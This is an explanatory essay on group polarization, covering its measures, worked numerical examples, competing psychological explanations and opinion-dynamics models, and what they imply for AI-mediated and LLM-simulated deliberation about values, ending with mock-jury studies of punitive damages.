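# Group polarization in AI-mediated and simulated deliberation about values

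## What group polarization is and how it is measured

Group polarization occurs when discussion moves the average view of a group further in the direction its members already lean, as it often does. For example, people who mildly favor gun control may come to favor it strongly after discussing it with one another. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) brought this finding from social psychology into law and political theory. Among the cases it collects from several countries, moderately feminist women became more strongly feminist after discussion, and French citizens became more critical of the United States and its intentions in giving economic aid.

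The research goes back to 1961, when James Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave management students twelve problems about risk. One asked how likely a new company's success had to be before a man with a secure job should join it. The students answered alone, then agreed on an answer as a group, then answered privately again. As Sunstein recounts, twelve of the thirteen groups tended toward riskier answers than their members had given alone. Of the private opinions, 39 percent moved toward risk, 16 percent moved toward caution, and the rest did not change. Psychologists first called this a "risky shift", but later found that other problems, including whether to marry, reliably moved groups toward caution. In both cases, groups moved further in the direction they already leaned.

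Group polarization has drawn new interest because AI systems now help groups discuss questions of value, and because language models can simulate entire discussions without human participants. If discussion among like-minded people makes their opinions more extreme, the same shift could occur in both settings.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

Stoner's procedure measured both the group's joint answer and what members privately thought after the discussion. The *choice shift* is the gap between the joint answer and the average or median of members' private views beforehand. Group polarization concerns their private views afterward. If a committee signs a bold resolution for the sake of agreement but its members' private views don't change, there is a choice shift but no group polarization. Usage varies. Friedkin and Johnsen (2011), in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, use "choice shift"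 for any change in the members' mean attitude and "group polarization" for a change that follows the initial lean. The narrower sense of choice shift, which compares the group's decision with earlier private views, is more useful where an AI system drafts a statement for people to endorse, since people may endorse a statement without changing their minds.

*Convergence* is a fall in the spread of members' views, whichever way the average moves. It often accompanies group polarization. Sunstein points out that conformity alone can't explain polarization, because people who merely conformed would gather around the average of their starting positions, and in group polarization that average moves. He names two explanations for the movement: the lopsided set of arguments that a like-minded group produces, and members' wish to be well regarded by one another.

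In everyday speech, "polarization" means a society splitting into camps, which is different from group polarization. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguish nine meanings that researchers have given the word, and say the list is not exhaustive. Two of the simplest are the distance between the most extreme opinions in a population and the dispersion of all its opinions around their mean. A group that ends up unanimous at one extreme has become less polarized by the dispersion measure, although it may be a textbook case of group polarization. As Sunstein notes, when separate groups each move further in their own direction, the distance between them grows. That distance is a consequence of group polarization, and a study of a single group cannot show it.

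Political scientists call dislike of political opponents affective polarization. It is a feeling about people, whereas the other measures concern positions on issues. Researchers dispute how closely the two are linked. *Ideology and affective polarization*, a handbook chapter, examines whether citizens dislike people they disagree with or simply people who belong to the other side. A discussion could leave people further apart on the issue but fonder of each other, so a study that measures only warmth between opponents cannot show whether a group has polarized.

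### The formulas, with a worked example

Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, put polarization and convergence into formulas. Let M₁ and M₂ be the group's mean view before and after discussion, and SD₁ and SD₂ the standard deviations, which measure how far members lie from their mean. Then:

polarization = (M₂ − M₁) × S

convergence = SD₁ − SD₂

S is +1 if the group's mean starts above the midpoint of the scale and −1 if it starts below. On a seven-point scale, a move from 3 to 2 therefore counts the same as a move from 5 to 6, since both take the group one point further from the midpoint on the side where it began. A positive result indicates polarization, and a negative one indicates what Luskin and colleagues call moderation. The measure is undefined for a group that starts exactly at the midpoint, because it leans neither way.

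Take five people who rate a proposal from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly for), so that the midpoint is 4. They start at 3, 5, 5, 6 and 6. Their mean is 5.0 and their standard deviation 1.10 (dividing by five, since the five are the whole group and not a sample of it). Several things might happen when they talk:

| Where the five end | Mean | SD | Polarization | Convergence | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
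| 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5.8 | 0.40 | +0.8 | +0.70 | polarized and converged |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | +1.10 | converged only |
| 4, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 6.0 | 1.10 | +1.0 | 0 | polarized only |
| 2, 4, 5, 7, 7 | 5.0 | 1.90 | 0 | −0.80 | spread out, no polarization |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 0 | −3.0 | +1.10 | converged, and "moderated" |

In the last row, the group has moved from mild support to firm opposition and is now two points from the midpoint instead of one, yet the formula gives a large negative number. Luskin and colleagues accept this result because they define moderation as movement away from the nearer extreme, and a group can move so far in that direction that it ends up more extreme on the other side. Such reversals are rare. The two measures are also fairly independent in practice. Their correlation was only .358 across 2,601 pairs of a group and an issue from 21 Deliberative Polls,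 events at which randomly sampled citizens discuss policy in small groups. We can therefore infer little about whether a group polarized from a report that it "came together".

The scale also limits how much polarization can be measured. The group of five starts at 5.0, so it can move up by at most two points. A group that starts at 6.5 can move up by only half a point, however strongly its members come to feel. A small shift near the end of the scale is therefore weak evidence that the members' views did not become more extreme.

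### Who moved, and compared with what

A change in the mean does not show whose views changed. Suppose the five members in the first row of the table stay in the same order from lowest to highest. Then the person at 3 moved to 5, the two at 5 moved to 6, and the two at 6 stayed there. The members moved four points in total, and the one who started out opposed accounts for two of them.

*Group-Induced Extremization*, a 1973 review by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, argued that much of the early evidence for polarization came from *majority shift*, which is movement toward the side that most members held at the start. In its example, four people on a scale from −5 to +5 start at +5, +2, +1 and −2, and only the dissenter moves, from −2 to 0. The group's mean rises from 1.5 to 2.0, which counts as polarization, even though no supporter has become more extreme and the members' average distance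 from the midpoint has fallen from 2.5 to 2.0. The review did not attribute all polarization to majority shift, because one experiment had found individual positions becoming more extreme as well. When a procedure that seeks consensus raises the group's mean, researchers therefore need the individual answers to tell whether it won over holdouts or made the majority more extreme.

Polarization can be measured relative to each group's initial lean or that of the whole sample. Many experiments divide a large sample into small groups, and by chance a few groups will lean the opposite way from the sample as a whole. If most participants favor a proposal but one group of four starts slightly against it and ends more strongly against it, that group has polarized relative to its own lean. When the results are averaged across the sample, its movement offsets that of the other groups. Lamm and colleagues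 used "extremization" for a group's movement relative to its own lean and "polarization" for the sample's movement relative to the sample's lean. The formula of Luskin and colleagues uses each group's own lean.

If a study reports individual answers only as means and standard deviations, it can hide who moved where. The end positions 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 could also come about if the dissenter moved to 6 while one of the two most enthusiastic members dropped back to 5. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) propose detecting such changes in order with Kendall's rank correlation, which equals 1 when members keep their order, however far they move, and falls as they overtake one another. On their reading, a score near 1 fits conformity or entrenchment, and a lower one suggests that people reconsidered. The second inference is weaker because people who answer carelessly also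 change places, which is one reason to compare the score with that of people who did not deliberate.

A control group also matters when measuring convergence. In two large online polls that Goyal and colleagues analyzed, control groups that took the survey twice without discussion in between also drew closer together. Without a control group, a researcher could attribute convergence to discussion when it came from repeating the questions. This may be less of a problem for shifts of the mean, because Lamm and colleagues report that repeating the questions without discussion had no effect in the early experiments that checked.

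### Two uses of AI

A language model is a program that developers first train to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then train further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It can summarize a hundred written opinions, and it can also write a new one in almost any voice. These abilities give it two quite different roles in deliberation.

In AI-mediated deliberation, the model works for a group of people. An *AI mediator* reads what each member has written and drafts a joint statement for them to endorse; the members criticize the draft, and the mediator revises it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the best-known example, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. An *AI facilitator* takes part in a live conversation, summarizing, prompting quiet members or adding arguments. In both cases the opinions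 belong to people, whom researchers can survey before and after. Because a mediator produces a text for the group to endorse, choice shift is the natural thing to measure first. To find out whether the members themselves have polarized, researchers have to ask them privately.

In the other role, language models replace the people. A researcher gives each of several copies of a model a *persona*, a description of someone to speak for, such as a retired nurse with strong religious convictions. The copies exchange messages for a few rounds, and the researcher records their stated positions at the start and at the end. This is *simulated deliberation*, and the formulas apply to it unchanged. Interpreting the result is harder, because a model may tend to return to a particular position, its *model prior*, whatever the other participants say. If the prior is on the same side as the simulated group's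 starting average but more extreme, the average will drift toward it and the result will look exactly like group polarization. Starting a second group on the opposite side would help distinguish the two, because group polarization should move that group further out on its own side, while a strong prior should pull it back.

Somebody has to decide how an AI system should act where people disagree, and a company that decides alone has no special authority to do so. Deliberation can let the people affected hear one another's reasons and have a say. Tessler and colleagues begin with a case from before language models, the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. The rules had to weigh time on the waiting list against the years of life a transplant would add, and critics objected that they were unfair to some groups of patients. Public consultation led, after 20 years, to a new algorithm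 with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups widely praised.

An AI mediator drafts a statement in seconds, while the human mediators in DeepMind's experiments needed several minutes, and in principle it could serve very large groups. Simulation would take even less effort because nobody has to recruit participants. A developer could run the same debate a thousand times, on questions that no assembly would have time for. For these reasons, some researchers propose deriving AI values from simulated debates. Tessler and colleagues list implementing "principles derived from democratic methods" among the things researchers have already explored with language models.

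### Why values are harder than facts

Sunstein notes that groups polarize over obscure facts, such as how far Sodom lies below sea level, as well as over politics and law. Researchers can look up the elevation to check whether discussion brought the group nearer to it, but they have no such reference for a question of values, such as how much weight waiting time deserves against added years of life.

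Luskin and colleagues address the difficulty with what they call a full-consideration attitude, the view a person would hold given unlimited information and reflection. Good deliberation moves people toward this attitude, but they concede that "we never know" what it is. If the five people in the example would average 6.0 after full consideration, their shift from 5.0 to 5.8 took them most of the way there. If they would average 4.5, the same survey answers would mean that they moved from half a point away to 1.3 points away.

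A more extreme view is not necessarily a worse one. Luskin and colleagues argue that hearing mostly from one's own side makes people's opinions more extreme, while inattention and ignorance keep them near the middle. Someone at 5 on an opinion scale because she has given the matter little thought may have good reason to move to 7 once she thinks about it. Sunstein worries about polarization far more than they do, but he similarly concedes that social cascades, in which people adopt a view because others seem to hold it, can have good or bad results. Both the antislavery movement and the rise of Nazism had features of a cascade.

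His remedy is to include a variety of reasonable views in the group, though he acknowledges that choosing the right variety already requires some judgment about the question under discussion. When the question is about an AI system's values, whoever recruits the participants or writes the personas makes that judgment, and it settles part of the answer before the discussion starts.

Researchers can still test the process. Luskin and colleagues suggest looking across many groups and issues. If groups routinely move much further in the direction they already leaned, social pressure is a more likely cause than the merits of the case. This inference assumes that the forces pushing opinions outward and inward in ordinary life are roughly balanced, which they think is plausible but cannot measure. A simpler check is to divide the same pool of people into separate groups. If a group with a slight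 majority in favor ends up strongly in favor, and a group with a slight majority against ends up strongly against, then the result depends on who happened to be grouped together. That would be a poor basis for a rule that an AI system applies to everyone, whatever the right answer is.

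## Why discussion moves groups, and what that predicts for AI

A group that leans one way might drift further because of the arguments its members hear, where they find the others standing, the kind of group they think they are, or the rule that combines their opinions into one decision. These explanations can all be true at once, and most early experiments could not tell them apart because all four predict the same direction of movement in a like-minded group. They differ in what would have to change for the drift to stop, and therefore in which actions by an AI participant are likely to matter.

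### Persuasive arguments

The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed the argument-based explanation of group polarization. In their theory, each person knows only some of the arguments on both sides of an issue, and her opinion reflects the balance of the ones she knows. According to the summary in Brauer, Judd and Gliner's *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (1995), people in a discussion mostly voice arguments for the side they already favor. Each member of a like-minded group therefore learns new reasons for the view she came with.

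Suppose three people each know two arguments for a proposal and one against, no two people share an argument, and every argument counts for one point. Each person starts at +1. If they shared everything, each would know six arguments for and three against, and would end at +3. If they shared only the favorable arguments, each would know six for and only her own one against, and would end at +5. If all three had known the same three arguments from the start, they would have learned nothing from talking and stayed at +1. On this account, the drift depends on how many arguments are new to the listeners and how one-sided the argument pool is.

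Experiments support both parts. People still shifted when they read new arguments without learning anyone else's position, and the number and direction of the arguments predicted the size of the shift well. Hinsz and Davis (1984), in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, varied the number and persuasiveness of arguments separately and found that both mattered. The effect of number is a problem for any version of the theory in which people average the strength of the arguments they have heard. In the example above, the average argument is worth a third of a point both before the discussion and after a full exchange, so someone who averaged them would not shift.

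The theory also implies that a group can move against its initial leaning if someone offers persuasive arguments for the other side that the rest have not heard. Sunstein cites evidence that this happens, and notes that on questions of fact, groups tend to move toward the one or two members who know the answer.

### Social comparison

The rival explanation is that members shift because they compare their positions with others', not because of the arguments they hear. People want to be seen, and to see themselves, as holding an admirable position, which on many questions means being somewhat ahead of the average. The psychologist Roger Brown described virtue as being different from the mean "in the right direction and to the right degree". Before a discussion, most members assume that they are already ahead in this way. When they learn that the others are just as far along, they move further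 to stay ahead, and because everybody does so, the average moves too.

If this explanation is right, people should shift when they see one another's positions, even without discussion. Sunstein reports that they do, and that the shift is about half as large as the one discussion produces. He cautions, though, that people may treat others' positions as information ("they must know something") rather than as a standard to live up to, which would produce the same shift.

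Burnstein and Vinokur raised a similar objection. They observed that people who saw others' choices changed their own only if they also wrote down arguments about the decision. On that reading, a person who learns that others are bolder thinks of reasons why they might be. *What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do …* questions the role of admiration, using two experiments with 122 students. The second experiment suggests that people admire an extreme choice because it implies that whoever made it had good reasons. If so, much of the evidence for social comparison also supports the persuasive-arguments explanation.

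### Setting the two against each other

The clearest test of the two explanations combines two subgroups of similar size on opposite sides of an issue, because the explanations then predict opposite results. If members compare themselves with their own side, each subgroup should become more extreme and the gap should grow. If they respond to arguments, the gap should shrink, because each side will hear many arguments that are new to it. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two such experiments with 455 undergraduates, in which the gap shrank a great deal. The usual group polarization also appeared but was small by comparison. The gap shrank less on popular topics, where people presumably had fewer new arguments to offer one another.

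This result favored the persuasive-arguments explanation but did not settle the question. A defender of social comparison can reply that people in a mixed group compare themselves with the whole group rather than with their own half of it. Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron argued in 1977 that both processes contributed, with comparison motivating the shift and arguments facilitating it. Burnstein and Vinokur answered in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that arguments alone were an adequate explanation. In 1995, Brauer and colleagues described both explanations as abundantly supported and generally accepted.

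In their own experiments, Brauer and colleagues found that stating a view more often made it more extreme, a cause that neither side had considered. In an ordinary discussion, people who hear a lot also talk a lot, so the experimenters varied the two separately. They formed 35 groups of four students who agreed on five political issues, such as national health care and cuts to the military budget. The students met in pairs for one minute at a time, and each spoke for 30 seconds on an issue assigned by a fixed schedule. Each student stated their own view on a given issue between zero and six times and heard others' views on it up to five times, and the two counts were almost uncorrelated. The effect of repetition was stronger in groups whose members reused one another's arguments, and a second experiment confirmed this by instructing some groups to reuse arguments and others to avoid doing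 so.

The number of distinct arguments alone cannot explain this, since repeating an argument that everyone has already heard should add nothing. Repetition and hearing one's own reasons from someone else seem to have an effect of their own.

### Conforming to a picture of the group

Sunstein's observation that conformity can't explain polarization applies to conformity to the group's average opinion. Self-categorization theory, developed by John Turner and colleagues, proposes that people who think of themselves as members of a group shift their opinions toward its prototype, the position they see as typical of the group. The prototype is the view that best distinguishes the group from others, and in a group that already leans one way, it tends to be further in that direction than the average.

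Self-categorization theory differs from the other two explanations in predicting that a group's shift depends on its rivals. A group that faces risk-taking rivals should move toward caution, but the same group should stay near its average if it has risky rivals on one side and cautious ones on the other. Hogg, Turner and Davidson reported support for this in 1990. Sunstein also notes that polarization increases when members feel they share a fate or when a rival group appears, and that seating people further apart reduces it. However, he does not treat self-categorization as a separate explanation because it overlaps so much with the other two.

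In *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2026) tried to measure all three kinds of influence at once, on a question of fairness. They put 240 people in Lyon into groups of five and randomly assigned them positions from rich to poor. Each person privately ranked seven ways of dividing real money, three times. The options ranged from a €60 total, with €26.50 for the richest member and €1.50 for the poorest, to an equal split of €11 each, which lowered the total to €55. Between the first and second rankings, 175 people discussed the options with their group in a ten-minute written chat. The other 65 only learned which options their group had preferred, then wrote a short essay alone. Before the third ranking, the researchers moved everyone into a new group.

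The design separates the three influences by removing some of them. Attachment to a group should disappear once the group is gone, whereas someone convinced by an argument should stay convinced. The essay writers met nobody, so of the three influences, only comparison could have moved them. The scale runs from 0 for the least egalitarian ranking to 1 for the most.

| Average score | First ranking | Second ranking | Third ranking, in a new group |
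|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Essay | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The chat moved people by 0.19. Attachment accounts for 0.09 of this, the part that disappeared once people were no longer with their group. Comparison accounts for 0.04, the amount the essay writers retained, and persuasion accounts for the remaining 0.06. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that attachment was the main cause, especially among the rich members, whose average rose from 0.08 to 0.39 and then fell back to 0.16 among strangers.

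The subtraction assumes that the three effects add up, and its estimates are unreliable for the smaller subgroups. For the middle members, whose own payoff never changed, the persuasion effect is 0.11 if we compare the final averages of the two treatments and −0.02 if we compare how far each moved. These estimates differ because the middle members in the two treatments started at different levels, and only 13 of them wrote essays. The groups were also not like-minded, so the experiment is better evidence about what moves people in a discussion about values than about polarization itself. Still, the rich members' retreat suggests that survey answers given right after a discussion may not be settled.

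### Majority rules

A group's decisions can be more lopsided than its members' opinions even if nobody changes her mind. Suppose 60 percent of a large population favors a proposal, and we draw five people at random and let the majority decide. The chance that at least three of the five are in favor is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

so about 68 percent of such groups will decide in favor. With nine people the figure is 73 percent, and with 25 it is 85 percent. Stacking the procedure amplifies it again. If five separate panels of five each send one vote to a final panel, the proposal wins 81 percent of the time. The arithmetic is symmetrical, so a view that 40 percent of people hold wins in only 32 percent of five-person groups.

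Majority rule has a similar effect when positions lie on a scale. Suppose five people are at 2, 5, 6, 6 and 6 on the seven-point scale. Their mean is 5. If the group adopts the majority position of 6, its decision is one point above the mean but has not shifted from the median. This is one reason to state whether a reported choice shift is measured from the mean or the median.

Majority rule explains a group's joint decisions but not changes in its members' private opinions. It therefore cannot fully explain the results of Stoner's original experiment, in which people's private answers also moved after the discussion.

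### What averaging can and cannot do

In 1999, Friedkin objected that explanations based on norms, decision rules or arguments treat the group as a unit and overlook who influences whom. He argued that shifts occur everywhere because some members have more influence than others. The mathematical models behind this claim are simple, and their limits help show what drift requires.

The basic one bears the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot. In each round, everyone replaces her opinion with a weighted average of the opinions in the group:

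xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

Here n is the number of members, xᵢ(t) is the opinion of member i after t rounds, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that member i gives to member j's opinion, so wᵢᵢ is the weight she gives to her own. No weight is negative, and each member's weights add up to 1.

An average of this kind can't be higher than the largest number that goes into it or lower than the smallest, so if five people all start at 5, they stay at 5. From one round to the next, the highest opinion in the group never rises and the lowest never falls, as Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) show in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*.

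The mean can still move inside the range. Proskurnikov and Tempo give an example with three people in a line, where the middle person listens to both neighbors, the two at the ends listen only to her, and everyone splits their attention equally among themselves and those they hear. They eventually agree on a position that gives the middle person's starting view a weight of 3/7 and the others' 2/7 each. If the middle person starts at 7 and the others at 5, the mean rises from 5.67 to 5.86, but if the person starting at 7 is at one end, it falls to 5.57. Unequal influence can therefore move a group, but it moves groups consistently outward only if the more extreme members usually carry more weight. They may well do so, since Sunstein reports that people tend to hold extreme positions more confidently and give them up less easily. The mean cannot move when influence is balanced so that the weights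 each person receives also add up to 1, as in the version in *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026).

Groups in the DeGroot model usually end in full agreement, which real groups often don't. The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds an attachment to one's starting point:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ[wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)] + (1 − λᵢ)xᵢ(0)

The new symbol λᵢ is member i's susceptibility, a number from 0 (she never moves) to 1 (the DeGroot model again), and xᵢ(0) is her starting opinion. Disagreement can now persist, but the right-hand side is still a weighted average of opinions from inside the starting range, so opinions still cannot leave that range. The original version, in Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), *Social influence and opinions*, allows an exception. There each person's settled opinion is a weighted average of everyone's starting opinions, multiplied by a constant δ. With δ = 1 nobody leaves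 the range. A larger δ would let them leave, but the constant would then be producing the drift and would itself need an explanation.

Something besides averaging has to push. In the arguments account it is new information, which changes what people think and not merely how they weigh one another. Another candidate is biased assimilation, the habit of accepting evidence for one's own view readily while picking holes in evidence against it. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, built it into the averaging rule. Opinions now run from 0 to 1, and with a single bias parameter b for everyone the rule is

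xᵢ(t+1) = [wᵢᵢxᵢ + xᵢᵇsᵢ] / [wᵢᵢ + xᵢᵇsᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)ᵇ(dᵢ − sᵢ)]

where every opinion on the right is the one at time t, dᵢ is the total weight that member i gives to others, and sᵢ is the sum of their opinions after multiplying each by its weight. In this rule the weights need not add up to 1. If b = 0, the rule is ordinary averaging. If b is positive, someone who leans toward 1 gives extra weight to support for 1. Let everyone start at 0.60, weigh herself and the others equally (wᵢᵢ = dᵢ = 1), and have b = 2. After one round all of them stand at 0.64, after two at 0.69, and they keep going toward 1. With b = 0 they would never have moved.

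Dandekar and colleagues asked a different question, whether people across a whole network grow further apart. They proved that averaging never increases disagreement between connected people, however strongly like-minded people cluster together. Their disagreement index would miss the drift in the example, because it is zero whenever all members hold the same opinion, whether that opinion is 0.60 or 0.99. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of such models, adds that biased assimilation polarizes most readily when people are connected mainly to others like themselves.

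The push can also come from a fixed position that attracts the group's members. Modelers usually produce drift by placing stubborn members at the extremes, according to *Choice Shift in Opinion Network Dynamics*, which presents a model without them. A stubborn member pulls the others toward her own position but never past it. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) found that some language models' confidence in an answer rose above every participant's starting level, so they added a constant pull toward a position that no participant has voiced. This pull represents a model's prior mathematically, and it can move a group outside its starting range without any new argument.

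### When a more extreme view is the right one

Simple probability shows when discussion should make a group more extreme. Three people consider a claim that they all thought equally likely to be true or false beforehand. Each then looks at a separate piece of evidence and becomes 70 percent confident. Odds of 70 to 30 are 7 to 3, and independent evidence multiplies the odds:

(7/3) × (7/3) × (7/3) = 343/27, or about 12.7 to 1

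That is a probability of 93 percent. When these three people pool what they know, they should become more confident than any of them was at the start. If the group settled on its average of 70 percent, it would discard most of its information.

Now suppose all three had read the same report. They would have only one piece of evidence among them and should stay at 70 percent. If two had read the same report and the third had evidence of her own, they should move to 84 percent. If 70 percent was everyone's starting estimate and nobody had seen any evidence since, their agreement would add nothing. So the same survey answers, 70, 70 and 70, can justify anything from no movement to a large shift, and someone who sees only the opinions before and after discussion cannot tell which case applies.

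The shift in the example of three people with three arguments each divides in the same way. Moving from +1 to +3 was warranted because the nine arguments together supported +3. The further move to +5 happened because each person never heard two opposing arguments. A careful member could correct for this by asking what the others had left out, but that is hard to do during a friendly conversation. When liberal and conservative groups move apart on the same question, as they did in the Colorado experiment that Sunstein (2009) describes in *Going to Extremes*, they can't both be getting closer to the same right answer.

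Some of this applies directly to disputes about values, because they are full of factual claims. For example, people can have independent evidence about whether a rule for allocating kidneys would leave older patients waiting longer. The argument also applies, though less easily, to confidence in a moral judgment. Three people might each be 70 percent sure that time on the waiting list should count for more than added years of life, each for a different reason. If there is a correct answer, or at least an answer they would all give after full consideration, their reasons together should support more confidence than each does alone.

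Agreement does not justify a stronger preference. If three people each think waiting time should make up 70 percent of a patient's score, their agreement is no reason to raise it to 93 percent. An opinion scale that runs from "strongly against" to "strongly for" mixes confidence with strength of preference, so a move from 5 to 6 could mean more confidence or a stronger preference.

Independent judgments are also harder to find on questions of value. People who grew up with the same religion or newspapers may give the same answer for what is in effect one reason. Copies of a single language model are even closer to the case of the shared report, because they learned from the same text. If ten copies are each 70 percent confident and none has information the others lack, their combined confidence should stay near 70 percent. Treating them as independent would raise it to 99.98 percent. Giving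 the copies different personas changes which considerations each one raises, which may be useful, but it does not give them independent evidence.

### Four predictions

If these explanations are broadly right, an AI system can add to a group's drift in four ways, and each should have a different observable effect.

If an AI summarizes a one-sided pool of arguments, members' private views should become more extreme. Even a faithful summary should have this effect because it preserves the imbalance, and results from Brauer and colleagues suggest that repeating members' own reasons back to them may add to it. The shift should be larger when the summary contains arguments that many members had not heard, and it should shrink or reverse when the AI supplies good arguments that the group left out. If balanced and one-sided summaries shifted views equally, arguments would not be the cause.

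Displaying the group norm should also produce drift, even without arguments. Members who read a line such as "most of you support this" learn where the others stand and get a sense of what a typical member thinks. Based on the older exposure experiments, the shift might be about half of what a full discussion produces. The effect should be strongest where members identify with the group, and some of it should fade once they leave, as it did for the rich members in Lyon. Hiding the tally until people have answered privately should remove most of the drift.

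When an AI selects text for a group to endorse, any shift should appear in the statement before it appears in members' opinions. Suppose a mediator drafts several statements and keeps the one that most members would sign. In groups of five drawn from a population that splits 60 to 40, the chosen text will favor the larger side about 68 percent of the time, and more often if the system selects in several stages, though the exact figure depends on its voting rule. The result is a choice shift. If members' private opinions later move toward the statement, signing it probably showed them the group's norm or gave them another occasion to state a view.

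An AI that brings its own model prior should pull every group toward the same place. It acts like a stubborn group member, and the Friedkin-Johnsen equation gives a rough estimate of the effect. If each person has a susceptibility of 0.5 and gives a fifth of their attention to an AI that stays at 7, people who all start at 5 end at 5.33, which looks like group polarization. People who all start at 3 end at 3.67, whereas group polarization would have moved them below 3.

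## Laboratory groups and mock juries

Psychologists developed these explanations in experiments with small groups, where they could control who talked to whom, about what and for how long. These experiments are the best evidence that discussion itself makes views more extreme. Most used strangers who talked briefly about a question they would never have to settle, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to longer and better-prepared discussions.

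### From risk to attitudes

The first studies after Stoner's *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* also used problems about risk. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* mentions taking a new job, investing in a foreign country and escaping from a prisoner-of-war camp. The early explanations of the risky shift were therefore about risk too. One, listed in Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*, was that people in a group feel less responsible for what happens. Another was that people play safe when they decide alone because they fear disappointment, and that they fear it less when theirs is only one vote among several.

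Both explanations imply that groups should always be bolder than individuals, but groups sometimes become more cautious. Researchers observed cautious shifts as early as 1962, and a later thesis by Stoner, *The effect of general values on cautious and risky shifts in group decisions*, dealt with shifts in both directions. The shift toward risk continued to replicate when groups discussed problems on which people lean toward risk, but it did not generalize to all group discussions.

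*A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* (2016) combined 126 effect sizes from 33 articles and found an overall tendency toward risk, despite five decades of mixed findings. The shift depended on how much members saw of one another's preferences, the culture where the study took place, how much the decision affected the people making it, and whether the task favored risk or caution. The last condition makes the overall tendency hard to interpret. If most experimenters chose problems on which people lean toward risk, the average shift will be risky even if groups only amplify the lean they start with.

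In *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes* (1969), Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni extended the finding beyond risk. They had 140 French secondary-school boys discuss Charles de Gaulle and the Americans. The boys began with a favorable view of de Gaulle and an unfavorable one of Americans, and both views were stronger after discussion. Neither topic involved a gamble, so an explanation limited to gambles could not account for the result. The reference publisher EBSCO also concludes from the study that polarization is likely when the subject matters to the participants. In older conformity experiments, by contrast, people matched lines by length, and probably few of them cared about the answer.

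On each question, though, the French students as a whole leaned one way, so anything else that made them warmer toward de Gaulle during the session would have produced the same result. A 1970 study by David Myers and George Bishop avoided this problem by using groups on both sides. According to the summary in Myers's *Social Psychology* (2015), talking about racial issues increased prejudice among high-school students in a high-prejudice group and reduced it in a low-prejudice group, which an influence that pushed everyone the same way could not have done.

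By the 1980s, researchers were arguing mainly about causes. Daniel Isenberg's *Group Polarization: A Critical Review and Meta-Analysis* (1986) pooled experiments from 1974 to 1982 that had tested social comparison, persuasive arguments or both. He concluded that both contribute and that the effects of arguments tend to be larger. His effect sizes measure how well each explanation did in experiments designed to test it. They don't show how far an ordinary group will move on an ordinary question, though people often cite them as a measure of how strong group polarization is. Isenberg also relied on published experiments, and those that find no shift are less likely to be published. Later studies with more varied participants are more useful for estimating how far groups move on questions of public concern.

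### Punishment in points and in dollars

*Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman, was one of the largest mock-jury studies. It examined punitive damages, the money that an American civil jury can order a defendant to pay as punishment, on top of compensation for the harm. More than 3,000 people eligible for jury service took part, in over 500 mock juries of six. Each juror first judged a case privately, and the jury then deliberated and tried to agree on a verdict. The researchers measured punishment both as a rating on a scale starting at zero and as a sum in dollars.

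The ratings showed the usual polarization. When jurors privately favored severe punishment, the jury's rating tended to be higher than its median member's, and when they favored mild punishment, it tended to be lower. Dollar awards, however, rose in almost all cases, including many in which the jurors had started with modest sums. Among the juries that awarded damages, 27 percent chose a figure at least as high as the highest that any of their six members had named beforehand.

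Compromise does not easily explain that last result. If each jury had picked one member's figure at random, and all its members had named different sums, about 17 percent of juries would have chosen the highest. Averaging the figures would almost never have produced a sum that high.

Schkade and colleagues attribute the rise to a *rhetorical asymmetry* that gives jurors arguing for a larger award an advantage over those arguing for a smaller one. A juror who wants a larger award can say that a big company won't notice a small one or that other companies need a warning, while a juror who wants a smaller award risks sounding as if she were excusing the defendant. In terms of the persuasive-arguments account, the question itself tilts the argument pool toward larger awards, even before the jurors are chosen.

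Low ratings fell, however, but they should have risen too if arguments for severity were better in general. The asymmetry must therefore have something to do with money. A rating scale has a top, so jurors can place moderately bad conduct near the middle. Because dollars have no upper limit, a juror who thinks the conduct moderately bad has little to go on in choosing between $50,000 and $5 million. Once the jurors agree that the defendant should pay something, nothing in the scale stops the figure from rising.

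The measured shift also partly reflects the choice of baseline. Schkade and colleagues compared each award with the median of the jurors' earlier figures. If six jurors propose $0, $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $500,000 and $10 million, the median is $250,000 but the mean is $1.85 million. An award of $1 million would be four times the median but well below the mean. Some of the apparent severity may therefore come from juries that gave a little weight to one member's very large figure. This can't explain awards above every member's figure, but it could explain many of the smaller rises.

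Either way, the study measured a choice shift, which need not mean that any juror privately came to favor a larger award.

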